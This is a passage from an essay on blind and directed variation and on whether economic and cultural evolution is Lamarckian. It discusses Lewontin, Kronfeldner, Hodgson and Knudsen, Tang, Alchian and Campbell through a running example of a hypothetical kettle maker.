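# Intentional and blind variation in evolutionary theories of firms and cultures

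## What do blind variation, selection and Lamarckian inheritance mean?

Evolutionary theories of firms and cultures treat companies, technologies, customs and beliefs as populations that change over time. New forms appear, some last or spread more than others, and later forms resemble earlier ones. Charles Darwin explained species in this way and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, thought that natural selection also acted on words and grammatical forms. The idea is harder to apply to human affairs because people plan. Genes do not mutate in order to solve a problem, but firms often change their products to do so. Many writers have concluded that culture and business evolve in the manner described by Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held, fifty years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, that organisms acquire useful traits during life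 and pass them on. Whether those writers are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "Lamarckian" and what they think Darwin's theory requires.

### A kettle with a stiff lid

A hypothetical kettle maker's sales fall by a fifth in one year, and the staff who handle returns keep hearing that the lid is too stiff. The designers draw four new lids. The firm tests them on a few hundred customers, drops three and puts the fourth into production, and sales recover. Over the next few years, a rival that kept its stiff lid goes out of business, and two others copy the new one.

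Variation is the appearance of new forms, which in this example is the drawing of the four lids. Selection is change in a population that results from some variants lasting, growing or being copied more than others. It happens inside the firm when the firm discards three drawings, and again in the market when the stiff-lidded rival loses its customers. Inheritance is whatever makes later kettles resemble earlier ones. Next year's model starts from this year's drawings, and the two imitators start from a kettle they bought and took apart.

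Customers' dislike of stiff lids makes the old kettle lose market share, and it also led the designers to draw looser lids instead of, say, new handles. In textbook biology, the causes of a mutation are unrelated to the causes of its later success. In the kettle firm they overlap, and most of the argument about Lamarck is about what follows from that overlap.

### What selection needs

The statement of Darwin's theory that philosophers and biologists quote most often comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled the argument down to three conditions:

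1. The individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. These different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. In the usual shorthand, fitness is heritable.

As long as the three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that the conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. They don't require a struggle over scarce resources either, since two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth will change in proportion if one divides faster. The individuals also need not be organisms. One of his examples is a set of test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA. In the presence of a chemical that slows the copying, ordinary RNA doubled every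 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. If equal amounts of the two are mixed with the chemical present, there will be about four mutants for every ordinary strand after a little over eight minutes.

The mutant in that experiment arose from a copying mistake, but the arithmetic would be the same if a chemist had designed the resistant strand and added it to the tube. The strands' doubling times determine what happens next, however the mutant arose. So Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be random.

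Not all philosophers have accepted this. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith notes that a few summaries of the theory do include a randomness condition, among them a 1999 paper on culture that Lewontin co-wrote. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) leaves the condition out, but he says this is an assumption and doesn't argue for it at length. He concedes that when variation is adaptively directed, selection can still occur but may explain less than it would if the variation were random. That seems right, and for firms it makes the interesting question how much of the result selection explains, rather than whether selection happens.

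Godfrey-Smith also corrects Lewontin's third condition by requiring only the trait, not fitness, to be heritable. If tall individuals in one generation leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Similarly, selection can make loose kettle lids more common in one year even if customers stop caring about lids the year after.

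Another problem is that firms seldom have offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but he is inclined to say that death alone is only a part of evolution by natural selection. The same would be true of a kettle market in which the firms making stiff-lidded kettles close, nobody enters and nobody copies. Anyone who applies Lewontin's conditions to business therefore has to say what gets copied. It could be the design, or it could be what evolutionary economists call a routine, a firm's regular way of doing something, which persists while the staff come and go. For firms, it is simplest to count survival and growth as selection alongside copying, though this is looser than the biologist's usage.

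### What "blind" means

A variation is blind when its chance of arising does not depend on whether it would help. The philosopher of science Maria Kronfeldner takes this definition from evolutionary biology because she holds that anyone comparing ideas with mutations should first settle what "blind" means in biology. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner 2009) cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's formal version. Let u be the probability that gene version A mutates to version a, and v the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if u is greater than v and a's greater fitness is the reason. Otherwise it is undirected, or blind.

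A made-up example shows why the "reason" clause matters. Suppose a gene in some bacteria has two versions, A and a. In each generation, A mutates to a with probability 3 in 100,000, and a mutates back to A with probability 1 in 100,000. Bacteria with a grow 1% faster than bacteria with A in warm water and 1% slower in cold water. Neither mutation rate depends on the water temperature.

This mutation is biased because it is three times as likely in one direction as in the other. It is also blind because the bias is the same whether a helps or harms. If neither version had an advantage, the population would settle where mutations in the two directions balance. If p is the share of a, this happens when u(1 − p) = vp, so p = u/(u + v), or three quarters. With the growth differences included, mutation in cold water adds new copies of a at a rate of about 0.00003 per generation while selection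 removes about 1% of those present, so the share of a settles near 0.00003/0.01, or 0.3%. In warm water, the mutational bias is the same, but selection removes A instead, leaving it at about 0.1%.

If A instead mutated to a at a rate of 3 in 100,000 in warm water but only 1 in 100,000 in cold water, and did so *because* a is useful in the warm, the variation would be directed. If warmth merely sped up that chemical reaction, and a happened to be useful there, the mutation would still be blind. Even directed variation would have little effect by itself in this case. In each generation, 99,997 out of 100,000 copies of A would stay the same, and a would spread in warm water almost entirely because it grows faster. So knowing that variation is directed is not enough to conclude that selection is unimportant. That also depends on how strongly the variation is directed and how often it occurs.

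Blindness gets mixed up with several other ideas:

- *Uncaused.* Mutations have causes. Ultraviolet light and certain chemicals raise the rate at which they occur, and this is compatible with blindness so long as the useful ones do not become more frequent on account of being useful.
- *Equally likely.* Some parts of a genome mutate more than others. Kronfeldner traces part of the confusion to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who made "blind variation" a slogan for the study of creative thought and once wrote as if correct trials had to be no more likely than incorrect ones.
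- *Unconstrained.* An animal whose forelimbs have become wings is not going to grow arms in their place. Limits of this kind come from past evolution, whereas directed variation would respond to what is useful now.

The everyday meaning of "random" is misleading here. Wagner (2012) quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's remark that in ordinary speech "a random event is one without order, predictability or pattern". Mutation has plenty of order and pattern, but a mutation's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would be useful.

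Falling sales caused the kettle firm's redesign, but that alone does not make it directed. If the managers had rolled dice to choose which part to alter, falling sales would still have triggered the change, but the change would have been blind. A constraint, such as machines that can press only round lids, does not make the redesign directed either, because the constraint would hold whatever customers wanted. The redesign is directed because the designers knew about the complaints and drew looser lids for that reason.

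They did not know that the lids would sell, though, so whether the lids were blind variations depends on what "blind" means. When critics asked Campbell to be clearer, he said that he meant "unjustified", in the sense that nobody knows in advance whether the new idea is any good. The four lids were blind in that sense but not in the biologist's. Kronfeldner describes the two usages as different ways of dividing a single scale, which runs from no connection between the causes of variation and the causes of selection to a complete one. Biologists call variation blind only if there is no connection, while Campbell's usage calls it blind unless the connection is complete. Kronfeldner recommends keeping the biologist's meaning, which is good advice, if only because "directed" can then come in degrees while "blind" cannot. Psychologists and philosophers still argue over whether foresight defeats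 a Darwinian account of culture, and some of that argument is a disagreement about where to divide the scale.

### Three things "Lamarckian" can mean

A writer who says that culture is Lamarckian might be making any of three logically independent claims. Arne Dietrich, who writes on creativity and the brain, credits Kronfeldner with the insight that an evolutionary process can have some features without others. He calls this insight critical and builds on it in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture* (2025).

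**Lamarckian inheritance** is the inheritance of acquired characters, meaning that offspring start with changes their parent underwent during its life. Biologists gave this idea up after August Weismann argued in the late nineteenth century that only egg and sperm cells carry heredity, so changes to the rest of the body are not passed on. Culture has no such barrier, because people teach what they have learned, and a firm that has loosened its kettle lids goes on making loose lids. Economists dispute whether this counts as Lamarckian, because the answer depends on what one treats as the parent. Lewontin's three conditions can be met either way. They all hold if kettle makers alter their lids, keep the alterations and then grow at different rates because of them. Inheritance of acquired traits also seems compatible with Darwinism, since Darwin himself believed in it. He supposed, as the Stanford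 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that every part of the body gave off tiny particles that travelled to the reproductive organs.

Cultural inheritance also goes beyond what Lamarck had in mind, because people learn from others besides their parents. In the nineteenth century, Italian women went from having about five children each to about two. Women with small families were not leaving more descendants, so natural selection on the women cannot explain the change. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built early mathematical models of cultural change, explained it by women learning from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. Their model could explain the decline only if women were inclined to adopt the preference for a small family even while it was rare. A practice can therefore spread even while the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. In principle,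 a fashionable routine could likewise spread among firms that it weakens.

**Transformational change** is a pattern in which a whole population changes because its members do. Imagine ten kettle makers, each with a tenth of the market. Suppose five make stiff lids and five make loose lids, none ever changes its design, and the loose-lidded firms grow from half of all sales to four fifths. The average kettle has improved although no firm's kettle has. Lewontin calls this variational change, and it is the kind that his three conditions produce. Now suppose instead that all ten firms begin with stiff lids, loosen them in the same year, and keep their shares of the market. This change is transformational. Lamarck's theory was of this second kind, because it held that the environment drew all members of a species in the same direction, so the differences between them played no part. A purely transformational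 system is an alternative to selection, and it is the only one of the three meanings that is.

**Directed variation** means that useful changes are more likely to arise because they would be useful. Lamarck held an extreme version, which Kronfeldner expresses in Sober's notation as u = 1, where the useful change is certain to appear because it is useful. Selection then has nothing to weed out, but in any less extreme case it still does. Suppose seven in ten firms that redesign their kettle lids improve them, when random changes would have improved two in ten. The variation is strongly directed, but the other three firms have made their kettles worse and will probably lose customers. *Darwinian evolution for culture* (2009), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, makes the same point with sound reasoning about engineers, who may believe that they reach solutions by thinking but still have to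 test them. Kronfeldner holds that directed variation is compatible with Darwinism in a wide sense, on which some sorting process is a necessary part of evolution, but not with the narrower textbook theory, which includes undirected mutation.

Her argument can be taken a little further. Her formula has only two versions of the gene, so if every change is certain to be an improvement, no differences remain. In a market, even if every redesign were an improvement, the improvements would hardly all be the same size, and firms with the better lids could still grow at the expense of the others.

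Dietrich disagrees with the separation of the three meanings on one point. He thinks that transformational and variational change are the two ends of a scale, and that a population's place on it follows directly from how directed its variation is. On this view, the better the members can foresee what will work, the more they change together. Directed variation and changing together plausibly often coincide, but the inference also assumes that all the members have equal foresight. Suppose that one kettle maker out of ten has perfect foresight, the other nine never change anything, and the one with foresight gradually takes over the market. Its new lid was as directed as a variation can be, yet the population changed entirely by selection. The pattern of change therefore depends both on how well variation is directed and, separately, on how widely foresight is shared.

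### Why this matters for people who direct AI

A principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. For example, a kettle maker is a principal if it has an AI system read complaints, propose lids and predict which will sell, so that its variation is more strongly directed. If every firm's variation became completely directed, the stiff lids would all disappear at once, and the principals' wishes would explain the market better than competition would. If the systems only improved firms' guesses, or improved some firms' guesses more than others', firms would still grow and shrink according to how their products did. The designs that became common, and perhaps the principals that became large, would then be the ones that did well in the market, whether or not anybody had set out to produce them.

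## Is economic evolution Lamarckian?

Evolutionary economists who call economic change Lamarckian mostly follow Winter and Nelson's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which presents a theory of firms and markets, partly through simulation models, as an alternative to standard microeconomics. Firms in standard textbooks choose the most profitable of all their options, whereas Winter and Nelson's firms don't know all their options and in most years do roughly what they did the year before.

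### Routines, search and growth

In this theory, a firm follows routines for making its product, setting prices, hiring staff and deciding what to invest. It keeps these routines while profits are good enough. When profits fall below the level its managers will accept, it tries changes to its own methods or looks at what other firms are doing, and it switches if it finds something that looks more profitable. Meanwhile, firms with good profits invest and grow and firms with poor profits shrink, so the routines of the profitable firms account for a growing share of the industry's output.

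Suppose two kettle makers each produce 100,000 kettles a year and sell them for £11. Firm A's routine costs £8 a kettle and firm B's costs £10. Both spend all their profit on expansion, and every £30 buys the capacity to make one more kettle a year. A then grows by 10% a year and B by 3.3%. After five years, A makes 58% of the kettles, and the average cost has fallen from £9 to about £8.85, although neither firm has changed how it works. If B's managers now decide that £1 profit a kettle is too little, search for a better method and copy A's, the average immediately falls by about another 85 pence, to £8.

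Winter and Nelson openly called their theory Lamarckian for two reasons. Firms retain what they learn in their routines, so the theory allows for the inheritance of acquired traits. It also treats adversity as a prompt for variation, since new methods tend to appear when firms are in trouble.

The point about trouble is a weaker reason to call economic evolution Lamarckian, because it is more about when firms change than what they change to. Poor profits could lead B to change its methods blindly, as the kettle managers would have done by rolling dice. If B copies A because A makes more money, the variation is directed. Even then, the label's chief critics, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), see no conflict with Darwin. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, they point out that most organisms anticipate and strive to some degree, and that Darwinism requires only that intentions have causes. They add that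 Lamarck himself made little of will or volition, and that a hostile critic, Georges Cuvier, was the source of that association. They object instead to the claim about inheritance.

### Genotype, phenotype and fleas

In biology, an organism's genotype is its complete set of genetic instructions, and its phenotype is the organism that develops from those instructions in a particular environment, including its behaviour. Hodgson and Knudsen count inheritance as Lamarckian only if a trait that an organism acquires in its phenotype strengthens the instructions for that trait in its own genotype, and the strengthened instructions then pass to the next generation.

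They illustrate this with an imaginary planet where giraffes evolve as Lamarck supposed. A mother who has stretched her neck can't give birth to a calf with a neck as long as hers, because it wouldn't fit in the womb. So the calf has to inherit a tendency to grow a longer neck than its mother's original genes would have given her. Merely inheriting a tendency to grow a long neck would not count as Lamarckian, since ordinary giraffes already do that.

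The distinction is needed to tell inheritance from infection. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism*, give the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some of them to another dog. The first dog has passed on something it acquired during its life, but no biologist takes this as evidence for Lamarck's theory. Hodgson and Knudsen challenge anyone who rejects the distinction to define inheritance in a way that excludes fleas, colds and contagious laughter.

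They then apply the test to culture, starting with ideas. If an idea is a kind of instruction, then passing it on means copying instructions, as the philosopher David Hull argued, and nobody has inherited an acquired characteristic. If an idea is a characteristic, its spread from one person to another is contagion. This argument leaves out the case where doing something changes the instructions and somebody then copies the changed version. That case comes up with habits and routines, which are Hodgson and Knudsen's own candidates for social genotypes. They treat a habit as a person's disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a routine as a similar disposition in an organisation, which depends on the habits of its staff. What people do on a given day is the phenotype.

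### A factory learns a technique and opens a second plant

Suppose a kettle maker's manual specifies warming the steel to 30 degrees before pressing lids, and 8 lids in 100 crack. One winter the operators start warming it to 40 degrees, and 3 in 100 crack. At first this changes only the plant's phenotype. By spring the operators do it without thinking, so practice has strengthened the disposition. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that this happens. If the firm then opens a second plant, whether the test is met depends on how its operators learn the process.

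Hodgson and Knudsen hold that the Lamarckian description fails if recruits spend a week at the old plant and copy what they see. The recruits copy behaviour and form the habit later, by repeating the behaviour. They would have copied 40 degrees even if the operators had overheated the steel by chance that week and never made a habit of it. The distinctively Lamarckian step, from behaviour to habit in the old plant, plays no part in the copying, so Hodgson and Knudsen call it a "causal cul-de-sac".

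This seems somewhat overstated. Hodgson and Knudsen themselves say that the habit preserves the capacity to repeat the behaviour. If the second plant opens a year after the discovery, the recruits will see steel at 40 degrees only because habit has kept it there. But Hodgson and Knudsen are right that the recruits don't receive the habit directly, the way a calf receives its mother's genes.

The firm could instead change the manual to 40 degrees and send the new plant a copy. Hodgson and Knudsen regard this "blueprint" copying as the inheritance of genotypes, with no acquired characteristic involved. That is true of the copying alone, but the firm changed the number in the manual because of what the operators had been doing. Acquired practice strengthened an existing instruction, and the new plant started from the stronger instruction, which seems to fit Hodgson and Knudsen's definition exactly.

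Their best reply is that a manual holds only part of what a plant knows. Much skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't write it down, so recruits also have to watch and practise. The part in the manual still passes the test. Oddly, it would fail if an engineer had worked out at her desk that 40 degrees was better and had changed the manual before anyone tried it. The change would then have begun in the instructions, even though the second plant would be the same either way.

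A firm might also staff the new plant with a dozen experienced operators from the old one. They bring their habits with them, so the new plant starts with the old plant's altered disposition, and the cul-de-sac argument does not apply here either.

All of this treats the old plant as the parent of the new one. If the firm is the unit, it has only grown, and no inheritance has taken place. Hodgson and Knudsen complain that researchers on organisations often write "Lamarckian" when they mean only that a firm has changed its own routines, which Winter and Nelson's firms often do. Campbell's word "retention" may fit better than "inheritance". Tang (2017) notes in *Toward Generalized Evolutionism* that retention covers both the passing of information between generations and its survival from one round to the next within a single organism, while inheritance, strictly speaking, covers only the first.

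Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that the label "Lamarckian" is strictly valid at most in a limited case, and misleading even there. The factory example suggests the milder conclusion that the label fits some transfers between plants but not others. How many it fits depends on how often firms write down what they learn by doing and how often they move staff.

### Why acquired traits need a filter

Over the same winter, the operators will have picked up other practices. Suppose they have drifted from the manual in ten ways, of which four each save 10 pence a kettle and six each add 10 pence. A second plant that inherited all ten would make kettles for 20 pence more than the manual's original method. If somebody had removed the six bad practices first, its kettles would cost 40 pence less than under the original method.

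Hodgson and Knudsen imagine giraffes whose newborns inherit whatever their parents acquired. The newborns would get the rheumatism and failing eyesight along with the longer neck. Some acquired traits, such as a muscle that grows with use, come from the organism's existing instructions, and something must explain why those instructions produce useful responses. Others come from accidents, most of which cause injury. In both cases, they argue, only natural selection can explain why a species would pass on useful acquired traits and block harmful ones. They quote Richard Dawkins's remark that the Lamarckian theory can explain adaptive improvement only by riding on the back of the Darwinian one.

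The argument shows that Lamarckian inheritance is not an alternative to selection, but it doesn't show that the filter for firms must be market competition. A manager who counts cracked lids and drops the practices that raise the number is also a filter, and works much faster than bankruptcy. Explaining an industry depends on how well such managers can tell the four useful practices from the other six.

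Firms may not be very good at writing acquired improvements into their instructions. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that for an acquired trait to enter the genotype correctly, something has to identify which instructions to change. An error might turn a giraffe's acquired long neck into instructions for larger feet. The problem applies at least as well to factories. In the kettle plant, cracking may have fallen because a new supplier's steel arrived in the same month that the operators turned up the heat. If so, the manual now contains a useless instruction about heat and omits the change of steel.

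Stored instructions also cover conditions that are not currently present. If operators lose the plant's routine for hot summers by repeatedly adjusting to a run of cold weeks, it will be missing when summer comes. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore expect any workable system of inheritance, including social ones, to resist rapid rewriting. Otherwise, they say, every panic and fad would disrupt the passing on of tested knowledge.

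### "Misleading" rather than wrong

Nelson (2007) answered the attack on the label in a *Comment on* the article, taking up the phenotype–genotype distinction. Hodgson and Knudsen (2007) replied in the same issue with *Evolutionary theorizing beyond Lamarckism*. The distinction was awkward for the 1982 theory because, as Hodgson and Knudsen later observed, routines in its early versions were both the instructions that firms passed on and the performance of them. They regard separating the two as progress because one can then study how a firm learns while competition is acting on it.

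A defender of Winter and Nelson could argue instead that if a routine is both rule and performance, the biologist's test doesn't apply, and "Lamarckian" is a loose but harmless way of saying that firms keep what they learn. Hodgson and Knudsen would call the word meaningless in that case, though it's hard to think of an economist it has misled about a firm.

The economist Pavel Pelikan, who also wants to generalise Darwin's theory, agreed with Hodgson and Knudsen in *How to generalize Darwinism suitably* that such a theory could help explain economic change, but found theirs unsuitable. He proposed one modelled on developmental biology, with more attention to genomes as instructors than to genes as replicators. In *Evolutionary developmental economics* (2011), he wrote that most evolutionary economists seem to accept that economic evolution is partly Lamarckian, and that he found Hodgson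 and Knudsen's dissent difficult to understand.

They answered that he had misread them, as they had never denied that what a person or firm does can alter its dispositions. They objected that calling this Lamarckian is "misleading rather than strictly wrong", because the step that would make it Lamarckian plays no part in the copying. Hodgson's *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, whose full title ends "Right, Wrong or Misleading?", made the same protest against Alex Mesoudi, a researcher on cultural evolution who had described the pair as holding that culture is strictly non-Lamarckian.

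Pelikan had also called their focus on replication misplaced. They replied that his own talk of instructions that spread and rules that people imitate amounts to replication under other names, which seems fair. Pelikan (2012) gave his side in *Agreeing on generalized Darwinism*. Its title is almost the same as that of their reply, so both parties apparently thought by then they agreed on a good deal.

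One of Hodgson and Knudsen's supporting arguments is weak. They searched 121 economics journals, found 66 articles that used "Lamarckism" or "Lamarckian" and 1,522 that used "Darwinism" or "Darwinian", and concluded from this that Lamarckism is fairly unimportant in economics. But word counts are little evidence of how firms evolve, and five years earlier Hodgson and Knudsen had called the popularity of the Lamarckian description extraordinary.

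### Tang's wider evolutionism

Shiping Tang, who works on international relations at Fudan University, thinks that neither "Darwinian" nor "Lamarckian" should be used for the whole of social change. He proposes a "generalized evolutionism" that counts any process with variation, selection and inheritance as evolutionary, with Darwinian and Lamarckian processes as special cases. Tang reports that Nelson said he would be comfortable with this.

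Tang draws part of his case from biology. Some chemical marks on DNA change how genes act without changing their sequence, and parents can pass some of those marks to offspring. Tang calls such inheritance neo-Lamarckian because the marks can form in response to stress or diet. Hodgson and Knudsen had declined to judge similar claims, saying their own argument would hold either way.

Tang's account of the order of events bears more directly on firms. In Darwin's scheme, variation comes before selection, whereas in Lamarck's, according to Tang, selection comes first. The environment changes, and organisms then vary in response. He thinks the Lamarckian sequence fails in biology but may be the more powerful of the two in society, where people invent ideas to cope with problems they already have.

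That describes the kettle maker's redesign well enough, but "selection" seems to be the wrong word for the first step. Falling sales are a problem or, as Tang himself sometimes calls it, a selection pressure. Selection favours the new lid only after the lid has appeared and some customers have preferred it. Tang's reversed sequence is therefore directed variation followed by ordinary selection, and Hodgson and Knudsen would not dispute that it occurs.

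Tang also attacks the two concepts behind the genotype test. Hodgson and Knudsen generalise genotype and phenotype into "replicators", which carry instructions, and "interactors", the organisms or firms that host them and deal with the environment. Tang objects that selection can work without replicators, and that an interactor need not carry the information it benefits from. Young beavers, for example, inherit a dam without having it inside them. Similarly, if the kettle maker ships presses with the thermostats already set to 40 degrees, the second plant inherits what the first one learned, though its staff may not know why the steel is warm. Counting the thermostat as part of a "routine" would stretch the term, which is what Tang accuses Hodgson and Knudsen of doing in cases like this.

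Tang also criticizes Hodgson and Knudsen's account of who does the selecting. They accept that people select deliberately, as pigeon breeders do, but add that competition may then test whatever people have selected. Tang thinks this gives too small a role to power, because governments and other powerful groups often decide which ideas spread and can keep an institution going long after it has begun to make people worse off.

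### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Hodgson, Knudsen, Pelikan and Tang could agree on everything that happened when the second plant opened and still disagree about whether to call it Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen define "Darwinian" broadly, as variation, selection and inheritance of any kind, and "Lamarckian" narrowly. Tang says that they win by definition, and he has a point. But he also relies on a choice of definition, a narrow one, when he calls Darwinism restrictive because Darwin's own theory included common descent and gradual change. No observation of firms could show which definition is correct. Hodgson calls Lamarckism a "red herring", and Tang says the same of the choice between Darwinism and Lamarckism. Tang's verdict is better as far as the labels go.

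Several disagreements would remain even if everyone gave up the labels. One is about how much of a firm's learning can be passed on in writing. A firm opening three plants could train one plant's workers only from the manual, let another's recruits watch the old plant, and staff the third with experienced workers from the old plant. If only the manual-trained plant still cracked 8 lids in 100, that would support Hodgson and Knudsen's view that written instructions are not enough. If it cracked 3 like the others, then written instructions would be enough to pass on what the firm had learned in practice, which is the Lamarckian route that they think hardly matters.

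Hodgson and Knudsen's argument about noise implies that a firm that rewrites its manual after every good week should, in the long run, do worse than one that waits for several good months. If managers are good judges of what caused an improvement, the firm that rewrites its manual sooner should do better.

Researchers on organisations also disagree about how much established firms can change their routines. Michael Hannan and John Freeman have argued that they mostly can't, so industries change mainly when some organisations fail and others replace them. Writers often present this disagreement as Darwin against Lamarck. Hodgson and Knudsen rightly regret this, because the question is how much of an industry's improvement resembles the 15 pence that came from A's growth and how much resembles the 85 pence that came from B's change of method.

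Tang's claim about power is also testable. If he is right, harmful routines should last longest in organisations where the people who benefit from them also decide which routines to keep, and competition from better-run rivals should be slow to remove them. Hodgson and Knudsen would presumably expect competition to remove them eventually, so the disagreement is mostly about how long that takes.

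## Does foresight defeat a Darwinian account of culture?

A critic can object to evolutionary theories of culture without settling what counts as "Lamarckian". People choose changes because they expect them to work. If they are usually right, what customers wanted and what designers knew explain the spread of loose kettle lids, and selection does little more than remove the occasional mistake.

The objection does not require perfect planners. Suppose random lids would reduce profit by 20 pence a kettle on average, the designers' four lids would raise it by 30 pence on average, and the lid that test customers like best raises it by 40 pence. The final lid then earns 60 pence a kettle more than a random one, and the designers' knowledge accounts for 50 pence of that difference and testing for 10. If the designers' lids were on average no better than random ones, testing would account for all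 60.

Some critics go further and reject Darwinian accounts of culture altogether because people act on purpose. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, cites an anthropologist, a historian, a sociologist and a psychologist who take this view. The psychologist, Nick Chater, wrote that culture changes in a world of "sighted watchmakers", alluding to Dawkins's description of natural selection as a blind one. But a process can include both foresight and selection, as the lid example does. The claim that culture does not evolve at all is therefore much easier to refute than the claim that selection explains only 10 pence out of 60.

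### Success without foresight

One reply is that the future is too uncertain for intentions to determine much of what happens. The economist Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), pointed out that each action a firm could take has many possible outcomes, so the firm never chooses between two known profits. Suppose one lid might bring anything from a £1 million loss to a £3 million profit, and another anything from £200,000 to £800,000. Nobody can tell in advance which will earn more, so the managers can't choose between them just by aiming to maximise profit. The market, however, rewards the profits that firms actually make, whatever the reasoning behind them, and a firm only has to do better than its existing rivals.

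Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, though no traveller has changed course.

He also warned against treating a firm's long life as proof of skill, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has caught up. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and a dozen or so after a thousand. The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly √(2/πN), which gives slightly lower figures of about 80 and 8 pairs, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.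 A century-old firm may have been lucky, and one can't judge whether it was without knowing how many firms started out with it.

Alchian did not believe that firms choose at random, and his examples don't show that foresight is unimportant. If half the travellers had owned a map of the petrol stations, all the traffic would still have ended up on the same road, but fewer drivers would have been stranded. An economist who saw only the final traffic couldn't tell whether any drivers had maps. This may be why both evolutionary and mainstream economists like the article. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of its origins, evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their tradition, while mainstream economists take it as a defence of assuming that firms maximise profit.

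Sidney Winter later objected that success due to luck is hard to copy. If a firm doesn't know what made it profitable, its rivals can't find out either, and the firm may not be able to repeat its success. Alchian's example of the travellers illustrates selection but not inheritance.

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied the growth of firms, attacked the biological comparison in 1952. She thought innovations could be understood as people's attempts to do something, and that calling them chance mutations left them unexplained. She also objected that firms change their environment as well as adapting to it. A kettle maker can advertise loose lids until customers expect them, or lobby for a safety standard that bans stiff ones. Her doubts were partly political. Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, found that she suspected such analogies of a conservative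 bias, as in social Darwinism, and linked this to experiences such as her defence of Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia, against McCarthyism. These motives don't settle whether her arguments are right.

Penrose was right about innovation, because selection can explain why a lid spread but not why somebody designed it. Her point about the environment is less damaging, since beavers also change the conditions that then favour some beavers over others. Lobbying is a harder case for a Darwinian account, because if one firm writes the safety standard, its wishes explain the lids better than competition does. If several firms lobby for different standards, competition matters again, but it now favours skill at lobbying as well as at making kettles.

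### Selection inside the head

Campbell's 1960 paper on creative thought offers a way to include purpose in a theory of selection, by proposing that thinking is itself a process of variation and selection. An animal without eyes finds the gap in a hedge by bumping into the hedge until it gets through. An animal with eyes can rule out most of the hedge without touching it, and a person can sit indoors and work out which gaps a dog could use. Sight and thought replace physical trials with internal tests that take less effort, so Campbell called these tests "vicarious" selectors. Earlier selection supplied their criteria. Natural selection produced the eye, and the person's beliefs about dogs and hedges are those that experience has not yet eliminated.

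Similarly, a kettle designer might imagine a lid with a bare metal knob and reject it without making it, because an earlier model burned people's fingers. On Campbell's view, selection also produced the 50 pence that came from the designers' knowledge, but that selection happened earlier and partly in people's heads.

Campbell and his followers have made at least three claims, and evidence could count against at least one of them. Their position may look unfalsifiable because a defender can redescribe any successful plan as the result of hidden trials.

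One claim is that nobody can foresee a real discovery. Campbell wrote that real gains "must have been the products of explorations going beyond the limits of foresight". Kronfeldner points out that this is true by definition, since people who already knew the answer would not be discovering it. She adds that it would follow that an all-knowing god could not be creative. No experiment could refute the claim, and it implies nothing about how good people's guesses are.

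Another reply is that every good guess descends from earlier blind trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web article that follows Campbell, presents this as a postulate. It's plausible as a general account of where knowledge comes from, but almost impossible to check, because a defender who finds no trials in an inventor's notebook can look for them in the inventor's schooling or in the evolution of her brain. It also stretches the word "selection". An engineer who calculates that a thinner handle will bend relies on laws that people tested long ago, but the calculation itself isn't a trial that survived.

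The remaining claim is that people produce new ideas without any bias towards useful ones. This can be tested, and biologists have tested the equivalent claim about mutation. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate colonies of bacteria and exposed each to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance, every colony should have had a similar number of survivors. The numbers instead varied widely, as they should if resistance arose by mutation before the virus arrived. A mutant that appeared ten doublings before exposure would have left about a thousand descendants, while one that appeared a single doubling before would have left only two.

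Comparable evidence about people supports the opposite conclusion. Kronfeldner cites studies in which experts do better than novices at problems that need somewhat creative solutions, which is hard to explain if knowledge has no influence on which ideas come up. She adds that human thinking doesn't appear to work like genetic algorithms, programs that generate and test undirected variations.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has defended a version of Campbell's theory for decades, has tried to make blindness measurable. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) describes an idea by how likely the person was to come up with it, how useful it turned out to be, and what the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. In principle, a researcher could ask a designer to rate her lids before testing, then check whether the ones she thought of first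 and rated highest were the ones that sold. Simonton claims in the subtitle that creativity is inversely related to "sightedness". That would be an empirical discovery only if creativity weren't already defined to require that ideas be unlikely or their value unknown.

### Foresight and clairvoyance

Mesoudi defends Darwinian theories of culture without assuming that thought is blind. He first argues that critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. A clairvoyant inventor would make only designs that were going to succeed, as in Lamarck's extreme case, whereas real people extrapolate from the past and are sometimes wrong. This refutes the claim that any foresight rules out selection, but it doesn't help against more careful critics, who agree that designers make mistakes and ask whether the mistakes matter much.

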